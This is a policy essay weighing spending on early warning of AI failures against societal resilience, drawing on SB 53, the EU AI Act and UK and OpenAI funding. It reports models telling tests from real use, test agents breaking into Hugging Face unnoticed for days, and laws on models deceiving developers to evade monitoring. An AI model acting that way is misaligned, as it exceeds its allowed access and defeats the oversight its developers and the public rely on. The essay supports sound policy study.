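# Valuing early warning of AI failures against investment in societal resilience

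## The choice between warning and resilience

A government with a fixed budget for the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) could hire more people to test AI models before companies release them, or it could repair the computer systems of its hospitals. Officials might learn from the tests that a new model can break into hospital networks, help someone make a pathogen, or evade human supervision. The repairs would give them no information about any model, but they would make an attack on a hospital less likely to succeed, whether a person or an AI carried it out. This is a small example of a general problem in AI policy, which is how to divide a budget between early warning of AI failures and society's resilience to them.

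Neither option is plainly better. Testing covers many dangers at once but doesn't fix the weaknesses it finds. Each repair deals with one danger in one kind of place, but it keeps working even when nobody foresaw the attack. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey that more than 100 experts helped produce, describes an "evidence dilemma" behind such choices. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Spending on warning shortens that wait, while resilience makes it less dangerous, though some of the money spent on resilience will go to protection against things that never happen.

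### Early warning

Early warning is information that a harm is coming or has begun, received before anyone would otherwise have noticed. With AI, much of it comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists, runs these tests and tries to do so before models are released. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, the UK's AI minister reported that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to find risks early and test safeguards (Narayan, 2026).

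Warning can also come from monitoring systems already in use. A company may monitor what its own models do for customers. Public health agencies may run networks that screen for unfamiliar pathogens, which could detect an AI-assisted attack even if nobody knew AI was involved. Another source is incident reports, which record harm or near-harm involving an AI system and go to a regulator or a shared database. Several large developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have signed the European Union's Code of Practice for AI, and Bengio and colleagues note that signatories commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. In Britain, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how operators of essential services might report near misses.

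These sources differ most in their lead time, the time between a warning and the harm it warns of. An evaluation before release can give the longest lead time, since nobody outside the company has the model yet. An incident report usually arrives after somebody has suffered harm or come close to it, so it helps the next potential victim. Any of these sources can also produce a false alarm, and people who respond to one use time and resources for no benefit.

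### Resilience

Bengio and colleagues define resilience as how well a society's systems can "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to" shocks and harms. Their examples from computer security show what this means for a hospital. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, helps the hospital resist an intrusion. If an intruder gets in anyway, a network divided into segments helps it absorb the attack by isolating the infected machines while critical work continues. Offline backups let it recover without paying a ransom. Afterward, incentives to tighten security before the next attempt can help hospitals adapt.

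For someone dividing a budget, it is more useful to sort the same measures by whether someone must decide to use them. Standing protection, such as patched software, clean indoor air or a second proof of identity at login, reduces harm whether or not a warning arrives. Response capacity is the people, plans, stocks and powers that reduce harm only once someone decides to use them, such as a vaccine stockpile or a team that can rebuild a hospital's records from backup. A network that shuts off infected machines is standing protection if it acts automatically and response capacity if it waits for an engineer's order.

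Of the two kinds of resilience, standing protection tends to substitute for warning, while response capacity tends to complement it. A hospital that has already patched a flaw gains little from hearing that a new model can exploit it. The same news may be very valuable to a hospital that has not patched the flaw but has a team ready to fix it. A hospital with neither the patch nor the team gains nothing from the news, which is perhaps the most common worry about spending on warning alone.

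Bengio and colleagues classify several sources of warning as resilience measures. Their table lists early detection networks for biological attacks as a way to absorb a shock, third-party audits of AI models as a way to resist one, and incident reporting as a way to adapt. This is reasonable for judging what makes a society safer overall, since a country that spots an outbreak sooner absorbs it better. But a budget-maker can't use this classification to state the choice between testing models and repairing hospitals, because both count as resilience. For dividing money, detection networks, audits and incident reports belong with warning, because they all supply information that someone else must act on.

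Evidence on both early warning and resilience is limited. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI risks in particular, and report that reliable testing before release has become harder.

### From signal to averted harm

A warning prevents harm only if five things happen. Someone has to detect the signal, someone has to confirm it is real, and someone with authority has to decide what to do. Then people have to act on the decision, and the action has to reduce the harm.

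Suppose that testers examine a model eight weeks before its release, and that the model can break into a records system that many hospitals use. The testers may miss this capability, since Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. If the testers do find it, they or someone else must rule out a false alarm, which could occur if the laboratory's copy of the records system had weaker defences than the real ones. A minister, a regulator or the company must then decide whether to delay the model, tell the hospitals to patch their systems, or do nothing. To patch, the hospitals need a patch and staff to install it, and some of their machines may be too old to take one. The patch must also fix the vulnerability that attackers use.

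A failure at any one of these points leaves the hospitals no better protected than they would have been without a warning. If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds only about 59% of the time. If no hospital can install the patch, the chain never succeeds, even if the other four steps always do, and a government that doubled its testing budget would still avert no harm. Officials may still learn something from an unused warning that helps them the next time. Bengio and colleagues describe building resilience as a loop of this kind, in which people observe, orient, decide, act and then observe the results. But this learning comes too late for the people harmed the first time, and it helps only if there is a next time.

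The value of a warning also depends on response time, which is the time people need to confirm the warning, decide what to do and carry it out. In the hospital case, confirming the finding takes two weeks, reaching a decision takes three and installing the patches takes six. That makes eleven weeks, but the lead time is only eight if attackers strike on the day of release. The warning would still have some value, because some hospitals would have patched their systems before the attack, but it would be worth much less than the same warning given a month earlier. Officials can close the gap by paying for earlier detection or for faster decisions and repairs.

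The gap may be widest for AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. The UK Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that a major incident involving agents could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are built to handle. Narayan's statement of the same day described the government as taking its first steps towards a plan for responding to such incidents, while the institute that tests the models was already well established. At least for this kind of harm, Britain's capacity for warning seems to have been stronger than its capacity to respond.

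Standing protection is attractive mainly because no one has to detect, confirm or decide anything when a failure occurs. But someone has to choose in advance which systems to protect and against what, often without the information a warning would have supplied.

### How funders divide the money now

In October 2026, days before the annual budget, the UK government announced an AI funding package that involves a choice close to the opening one. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the announcement followed security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the itemised allocations at £621 million, of which £415 million goes to four security programmes. Much of the rest is industrial policy, such as money to invest in British AI firms.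 The table below takes the security items from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) and splits the biosecurity programme into its two parts. The last column sorts the items by the definitions above, which are not the government's.

| Item | Public money | What it pays for | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Testing new AI models, research, technical standards | Mostly warning |
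| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | AI for detecting and tracking biological threats | Warning, with some response capacity |
| Rest of the biosecurity initiative | £65 million | Stronger biological surveillance; medical countermeasures for priority pathogens | Warning and response capacity |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | AI tools that find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy | Standing protection, if someone then fixes the weaknesses |
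| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25 million fund for innovators | Mostly standing protection |

The Biosecurity Lab is the hardest to classify as warning or resilience. The Treasury describes the lab's £100 million as money for detection and surveillance, which would make it warning. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), published on the same day, gives the lab two initial jobs, earlier detection of threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments, and presents both as strengthening resilience. Neither announcement splits the £100 million between the two jobs. The Cabinet Office also cites up to £300 million in backing for the lab, but up to £200 million of that consists of commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. These are largely credits for using their models, along with privileged access and technical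 support. The credits may be very useful to a laboratory, but they can't be used to buy a stockpile.

The share of the £415 million that goes to warning therefore depends on how the items are classified. If only the AI Security Institute counts, the share is 29 per cent. Adding the Biosecurity Lab raises it to 53 per cent, and adding the other £65 million for biosecurity raises it to 69 per cent. It reaches 86 per cent if the vulnerability centre also counts, on the argument that the centre reports weaknesses and others must repair them. Even the lowest figure is debatable, because the institute writes technical standards as well as testing models. The government has little reason to settle the matter, because it describes all of this work as resilience. Narayan's statement presented model testing, near-miss reporting, plans for agent incidents and pilots that had used AI to fix flaws in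 government software as ways to strengthen the country's resilience.

The largest private pledge under the same heading has the same ambiguity. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and what it calls AI resilience. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, board chair Taylor expected the Foundation to spend at least $1 billion over the following year across all its programmes. In mid-2026 Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads the AI Resilience programme, reported in the essay *Resilience in the age of AI* that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. It covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The biological work includes tracking outbreaks early (warning), air cleaning (standing protection) and medical countermeasures (response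 capacity). The model safety work includes independent institutions to evaluate models, the same activity the UK funds through its AI Security Institute.

Later reports give larger totals but little detail. TMTPost (2026), in a Chinese-language report on the Foundation's latest tax filing, said that the Foundation as a whole had committed $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and had already paid out several hundred million dollars. One grant went to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and was related to its work on early warning that does not depend on knowing the pathogen beforehand. SecureBio also evaluates AI models, including OpenAI's, and has stated that the grant will not influence what it publishes about them. Its need to say so suggests that the source of funding matters more for warning than for resilience, because a test result loses value if readers doubt the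 tester's independence, while a hospital repair is equally useful if OpenAI's money funds it.

The company makes grants separately from the Foundation. It is paying the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, for an international system to share information about biological threats from AI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to…*. It has also committed $1 billion to cyberdefence for essential services in OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

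None of these announcements separates money for warning from money for resilience. The list of resilience funding in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) doesn't either. It includes the Foundation's pledge and much smaller items, such as a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI and up to £4 million in seed grants from the AI Security Institute. In *Biosecurity Strategy*, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) distinguish detecting an outbreak from living through one by sorting biosecurity defences into layers called Delay, Detect, Withstand and Combat. These layers classify defences rather than budgets, so sorting the British package into them would still require knowing how much of the Biosecurity Lab's £100 million will go to detecting outbreaks and how much to vaccines.

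## The case for spending on warning first

Most people who want to put warning first work on one part of it. They test models, run AI security institutes or campaign for incident reporting, and they usually defend that work rather than a whole budget. Taken together, though, their reasons amount to an argument about the budget:

1. Nobody knows which AI failures will come first.
2. No government can afford to protect society against all of them.
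3. Information costs little compared with the protection it directs.
4. People may be able to stop some failures, above all a loss of control over AI systems, only at the source and only if they see them early.

On this view, funders should first pay to find out what AI failures are coming, and hold back most of the money for protection until they know where to spend it.

### Uncertainty, cost and loss of control

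Experts who foresee a danger from AI may still be wrong about its timing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) covers eight kinds of emerging risk, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, unreliable systems and lost jobs, and reports that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), reports that new AI capabilities abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Computer security was already a familiar AI risk, but a government with money for only one or two risks would have struggled to predict when this one would become urgent.

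Protection is expensive partly because AI is used in so many places. A small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so one fault can spread to all of them. Testers need to catch the fault only once before release, while protecting users could mean separate work in every hospital, bank and school. However, the claim that full protection is unaffordable is more a judgement than a calculation, because nobody can estimate the cost of protecting against failures that haven't been described. Some measures, such as backups, also help against many different failures.

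Paying for information first might save money, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose ten different failures are possible, protection against each costs £100 million, and only one will happen in the next few years. Protecting against all ten costs £1 billion. If a £50 million testing programme can identify which one is coming, the total falls to £150 million. A government that had only £150 million and did no testing could protect against just one failure, with a one in ten chance of picking the right one. The example assumes that the tests work and that there is still time to build the protection after the results are in. Tests do miss dangerous capabilities, and every miss reduces the saving.

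Information can also look cheaper than it is because someone else pays for it. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but it appropriated no public money. The developers do most of the work, and some of it is costly, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*: OpenAI said that tighter security around the training and testing of its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A fair comparison between warning and protection would include such costs, even though they don't appear in a government's budget.

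The risk of loss of control is a reason to spend on warning first even if doing so saves no money. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Backups and vaccine stockpiles might limit the damage, but they wouldn't restore control, so the best time to act is while the system is still on its developer's computers. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause such scenarios. The Singapore Consensus, published in July, describes AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. A milder version of the argument applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers can't recall these models once they are published, so testing beforehand is the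 last chance to identify a dangerous one and withhold it.

Stopping a loss of control may not require action at the source, but it does seem to require early warning. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* lists measures that could work even after a company has deployed a dangerous system, such as ways to shut it down quickly and training to help officials resist manipulation by it. An emergency shutdown helps only if someone notices in time that it is needed. The philanthropic organisation also gave $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for research that includes how the US government could spot early "AI warning shots".

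### The evidence dilemma

Governments face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early on uncertain AI risks and waiting for more evidence both have serious drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues show how early action can go wrong with the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions, so a threshold based on training may miss some of the most capable ones. SB 53 has such a threshold, but it also requires a state department to review the definition every year, which makes an early mistake easier to correct.

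Major legislation typically takes years, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. A parliament that waited for proof before starting work might not finish until several more generations of models had come out. Waiting may not produce the proof either, since developers hold much of the evidence and often have commercial reasons to keep it to themselves. Perhaps the best reason for a government to pay for warning or require it by law is that this evidence may never reach officials otherwise.

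Warning eases the dilemma by letting people take moderate steps on moderate evidence. In 2025 several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released them with extra safeguards without waiting for proof of danger, and could relax the safeguards later if the fear turned out to be wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents SB 53 as an attempt to do something similar in legislation, by generating evidence now that can inform later policy. Bengio and colleagues, however, think transparency and reporting rules are too new for anyone to know how useful they will be.

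Even a good warning rarely removes the dilemma altogether. An official who learns that a model might help someone make a weapon must still choose between acting on incomplete evidence and waiting for more.

### What evaluators have built since 2023

The idea of using AI model tests for early warning goes back at least to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. They proposed combining dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could cause extreme harm, with alignment evaluations, which measure whether it would tend to do so. Developers would use the results to decide whether to continue training a model, whether to release it, what to tell outsiders and how tightly to secure it. Developers could also test a smaller model for signs of a dangerous ability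 before training a larger one, which would give them about the earliest warning that testing can provide.

Much of this now exists. Governments have set up institutes such as Britain's to run the tests. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. SB 53 now requires developers of the most advanced models to have and follow such a framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

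The internal summaries matter because a model can cause trouble before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an essay by a former head of the US cyberdefence agency CISA, reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 autonomous actions. OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents were responsible.

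### Near misses and the aviation analogy

The case for incident reporting draws on aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report near misses in confidence. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system, removes names from the reports and shares the lessons across the industry. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

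AI companies are in roughly the same position as those two airlines. Each sees its own near misses and has little reason to tell its competitors. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that mandatory reporting would narrow the gap between what companies and governments know, because companies might otherwise be reluctant to disclose serious events. It adds that real incidents can help settle disagreements about facts and policy. Voluntary collections have not filled this gap. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, holds more than 2,000 reports, but they cover harm that deployed systems have already caused rather than near misses.

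The analogy is weaker in some respects. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so the lesson of a near miss stays useful for years, whereas a lesson about one AI model may be out of date within months. Aviation's reporting system also depends on trust, because reports are voluntary and the people who make them have little to fear. The new AI laws rely more on mandatory reporting, and they cover accidents better than near misses.

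### Legal duties to report

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
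- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

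Deception is the only type of incident that can be reportable before any harm has occurred. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million. Developers and members of the public can submit reports through a confidential portal, linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. From January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the governor an annual anonymised summary.

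The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of these definitions. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators instead. LawAI thought it "far from clear" whether the break-in triggered SB 53 or the similar laws in New York and Illinois. Aviation's reporting system exists to collect reports of events like this, where something goes badly wrong but nobody gets hurt. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed a broader bill instead of vetoing it in 2024.

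*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after that veto, supplied many of the ideas behind SB 53. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the report anticipated difficulty in defining reportable events and in finding enough government staff and money to monitor reports of them. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, now wants the law to require monitoring for break-ins and similar incidents while developers train and test their models. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this requirement could also create an obstacle for OpenAI's competitors.

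The European Union's AI Act has two main reporting duties. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The Act as passed in 2024 gives their providers at most 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. Like most of SB 53, the Act's definition of a serious incident is based on harm that has already happened.

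Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The law also gives the AI Office a larger role in receiving incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could make it easier to see patterns across countries.

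### Information without authority

A common objection is that information is worthless if nobody has the authority to act on it. SB 53 seems open to this objection. Cal OES must review the reports that developers send and may pass them to the governor, the Legislature or the federal government, but the law gives it no power to delay or withdraw a model.

Advocates can reply that warnings often reach the developer, who does have the power to act. The companies that added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 didn't need an order from a regulator. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work on a model called Astra after deciding that it had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. In these cases warnings changed what developers did, but the developers were free to decide otherwise. OpenAI had also seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, which still happened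 (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

Another reply is to send warnings to someone who can act on them. The former CISA head proposes a weekly council at which AI companies and US security officials would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities. Its assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more testing, convene an emergency response or take the gravest risks to the president. According to the essay, an earlier partnership at CISA persuaded fierce competitors to share sensitive information but lacked "cadence and consequence". The proposal needs no new agency or statute, so it could be cheap. But much of the objection still stands, because the council would be useful only if the official had people and plans to call on.

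LawAI's argument suggests a third reply, that information can create authority where none exists. Recent events partly support this. Researchers had warned for years that AI agents might do something like the Hugging Face attack, but governments often dismissed the warnings as hypothetical, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Axios reports that after the attack, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and other states began asking questions. This is better evidence for incident reporting than for evaluations, since officials acted only after a real intrusion.

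### Testing as a substitute for harder measures

Critics also worry that, because testing is less controversial than delaying a model or making its developer pay for harm, a government or company may point to its tests as proof that it is dealing with the problem. The tests may also do damage if people treat a pass as proof of safety. Bengio and colleagues warn that risks aren't necessarily low just because a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, has found none. They also note that companies and governments already base important release decisions partly on evaluations.

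Advocates answer that testing is a route to the harder measures. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that developers would need other safeguards besides evaluation. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" of American AI governance. The law connects testing to action by requiring a large developer's framework to explain how the developer will reduce the risks its assessments reveal. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

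The advocates' answer would be more convincing if a lack of information were usually the obstacle to harder measures. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues want more research on evaluations, yet they write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They add that developers need stronger incentives and accountability before they will adopt the best methods. In those cases, a larger testing budget would mostly have revealed dangers that developers could already prevent.

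## The case for spending on resilience first

The argument for putting resilience first is older than modern AI. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasts two strategies for dealing with the dangers of new technology. Anticipation means predicting and preventing particular dangers. Resilience means coping with dangers once they appear, and learning from them. In *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, he gives a ban on certain drugs as an example of anticipation, and an industry that can invent new drugs for new diseases as an example of resilience.

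Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy, except when people knew what the danger was, when it would come, how to prevent it and how much prevention was enough, and then acted on that knowledge. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, the sociologist James Short (1990) reduces these conditions to how predictable the danger is and how much people know about the remedy. Society should anticipate the danger when both are high, as with a known software flaw that already has a patch, and rely on resilience when both are low. When only one is high, Wildavsky still leaned towards resilience, because premature prevention can do harm and uses up money that could have bought safety elsewhere. Spending on warning makes dangers more predictable but often adds little to knowledge of the remedy, so by this test a better forecast alone wouldn't usually justify prevention.

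Wildavsky's terms don't exactly match the division between warning and resilience. A hospital that patches a known flaw is anticipating in his sense, although the patch is standing protection. His argument best supports spare capacity, skilled staff, a variety of suppliers and other things that are useful against dangers nobody has identified. He also never proposed relying on resilience alone. In *Trial Without Error*, a 1979 letter written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he warned that doing so would overload society's ability to respond. He would have guarded in advance against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils.

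Short believed that even this gave anticipation too little credit. He argued that life has become safer partly because governments monitored public health extensively and found hazards that people had been living with without knowing it.

### Adapting to capabilities that have spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies a version of this argument to AI. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. Adaptation can therefore involve changing anything in society except which models exist and who can use them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't count, because it changes the model.

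"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" traces harm through five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation applies to the last three stages. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence makes that use less likely to cause the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows.

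One of their examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends fraudulent messages tailored to each recipient. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write such messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal weapon designs and sell them to a foreign government. The company can avoid some attempts by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and a credible threat of prosecution may deter others. If the messages arrive anyway, the company can defend itself with staff training and software that flags suspicious emails. It can also let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval, so that one stolen password is less useful. Mixing false documents in with the real ones can limit the damage if the criminal still gets the designs. The government can also give engineers reasons not to work for the buyer, who may need their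 unwritten knowledge to build the weapon.

None of this requires anyone to know which model the criminal used, or that the criminal used AI at all. Most of it is also standing protection. Even the false documents, which count as a remedy, work only if someone plants them before the theft. Some remedies for other threats, such as rerunning a manipulated election or restarting a power grid, are response capacity instead.

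Bernardi's essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* offers road safety as a precedent. Road deaths rose with the number of vehicles until around 1970, then fell even as the number of vehicles kept growing. Speed limits, safety campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving helped. So did seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones, but these are changes to the car, and they correspond more closely to safeguards built into an AI model. The timing is also discouraging, since cars had been killing people for decades before deaths began to fall.

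Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions on models, and they include a good deal of warning in it. They define resilience as the capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and carrying them out, and three of their nine recommendations concern measuring AI risks, outside scrutiny of developers and incident reporting. The case for funding resilience before warning therefore has to go further than theirs.

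### Resilience in place of restrictions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want resilience to replace many restrictions on AI. They first argued for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that treats AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet. In May 2026 they defended their position in another essay for the institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary state action.

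Kapoor and Narayanan describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts activity because of harms that officials expect but no one has demonstrated. It burdens people who aren't directly responsible, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses. And it bypasses normal government processes, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

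Advocates of spending on resilience first object to restrictions on AI mainly because they buy little time. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have had some success because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If restrictions can delay a dangerous capability by only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for its arrival. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. A breakthrough that made training much cheaper could still make these restrictions ineffective, and the damage would be worse in a society that had neglected its other defences.

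Kapoor and Narayanan also point to the history of computer security. When the internet let malicious programs spread from machine to machine, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Defenders responded with better operating systems, automated testing, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit the transition was painful. To make the next one less painful, they want schools, hospitals and power grids to have the kind of AI-assisted security testing that technology companies use.

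This is an argument against restricting models, not against warning. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders more time if done well, and they expect governments to build early warning systems as part of resilience. Their argument does affect the value of a warning, because if capabilities will spread anyway, a test result is of little use to an official who hopes to contain a model but much more useful to a hospital that can use the time to prepare.

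### Three premises and their limits

The case for funding resilience first assumes that AI capabilities spread regardless of what anyone learns about them, that resilience measures protect people even if nobody acts on a warning, and that one measure can protect against many threats, including natural ones.

There is good evidence that capabilities spread. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Keeping a model private doesn't always prevent the spread, since someone leaked Meta's Llama online a week after researchers gained access to it. But a new capability doesn't become available to everyone at once. The policy researcher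 Helen Toner calls the delay an adaptation buffer, and a warning at the start of it could still be valuable.

The premise about alarms has become more important as attacks have become faster. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg et al., 2026), a paper by Estonian officials, bankers and other experts, reports that attackers used to need months to exploit a newly published software flaw and now need days, sometimes hours. A hospital that takes six weeks to install a patch can't keep up, however good its information. But patching itself depends on news of a flaw, so faster attacks favour measures that work without it, such as offline backups and segmented networks. The premise also doesn't apply to response capacity, such as a vaccine stockpile.

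Perhaps the most attractive feature of resilience is that it protects against many threats. Backups help a hospital recover whether a criminal, a fire or a malfunctioning AI agent caused the damage, and clean indoor air reduces the spread of ordinary flu as well as engineered viruses. Narayanan and Kapoor call measures that help whatever the future of AI "no regret" policies. They prefer these partly because they distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, which often differ by orders of magnitude and aren't based on a record of similar events. A funder should count all the benefits of such a measure, including those unrelated to AI, but only if a health or infrastructure budget wouldn't have paid for it anyway.

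*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, gives a further reason to expect that warning will miss some failures. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which is that small faults in complex and tightly connected systems interact in ways nobody foresees, so some accidents are inevitable whatever safety devices the operators install. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems. Jackson recommends measures that keep the resulting accidents small, such as a limit on how many orders an agent can place in an hour, or manual controls that an electricity company can fall back on.

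Jackson also thinks that resilience could give a country an economic advantage. In his illustration, a country that adopts advanced AI late can overtake the leader if its accidents cost 5 per cent less. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that AI is worth £100 billion a year to each country, that accidents cost the leader £98 billion a year, and that the second country starts five years later. Its cumulative net gains overtake the leader's about seven years after the leader began. If accidents cost the leader only £20 billion a year, catching up takes 405 years. The argument is therefore strong only if AI accidents cost nearly as much as AI is worth.

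### Whether protection can keep pace

One objection is that society builds protection more slowly than companies improve AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that the use of AI in critical US infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to safeguard against its risks. Bernardi and colleagues accept that AI may create problems faster than society can solve them, and note that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

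More money may not be enough to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that resilience requires legislators, several agencies and many other organisations to work together, and that the US government isn't known for coordinating well. Restrictions on a few AI companies are tempting partly because a president can impose them alone. Jackson adds that a firm may hesitate to protect itself if its suppliers and customers don't protect themselves, since their failures can still spread to it.

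Advocates of resilience reply that defenders can use AI too, and that if they get the best models first, they may be able to find and fix flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. Defenders can also choose to protect fewer things. Raieste and colleagues think a country can't match its attackers' spending, and advise it to decide which services must not fail. They aim to make attacks "nondecisive", which is more achievable than stopping them all. Advocates also argue for starting early because construction is slow. A measure that takes five years to build is of little use if a government orders it after a warning that gives six months, though starting early means guessing what to build.

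### Countries without the institutions

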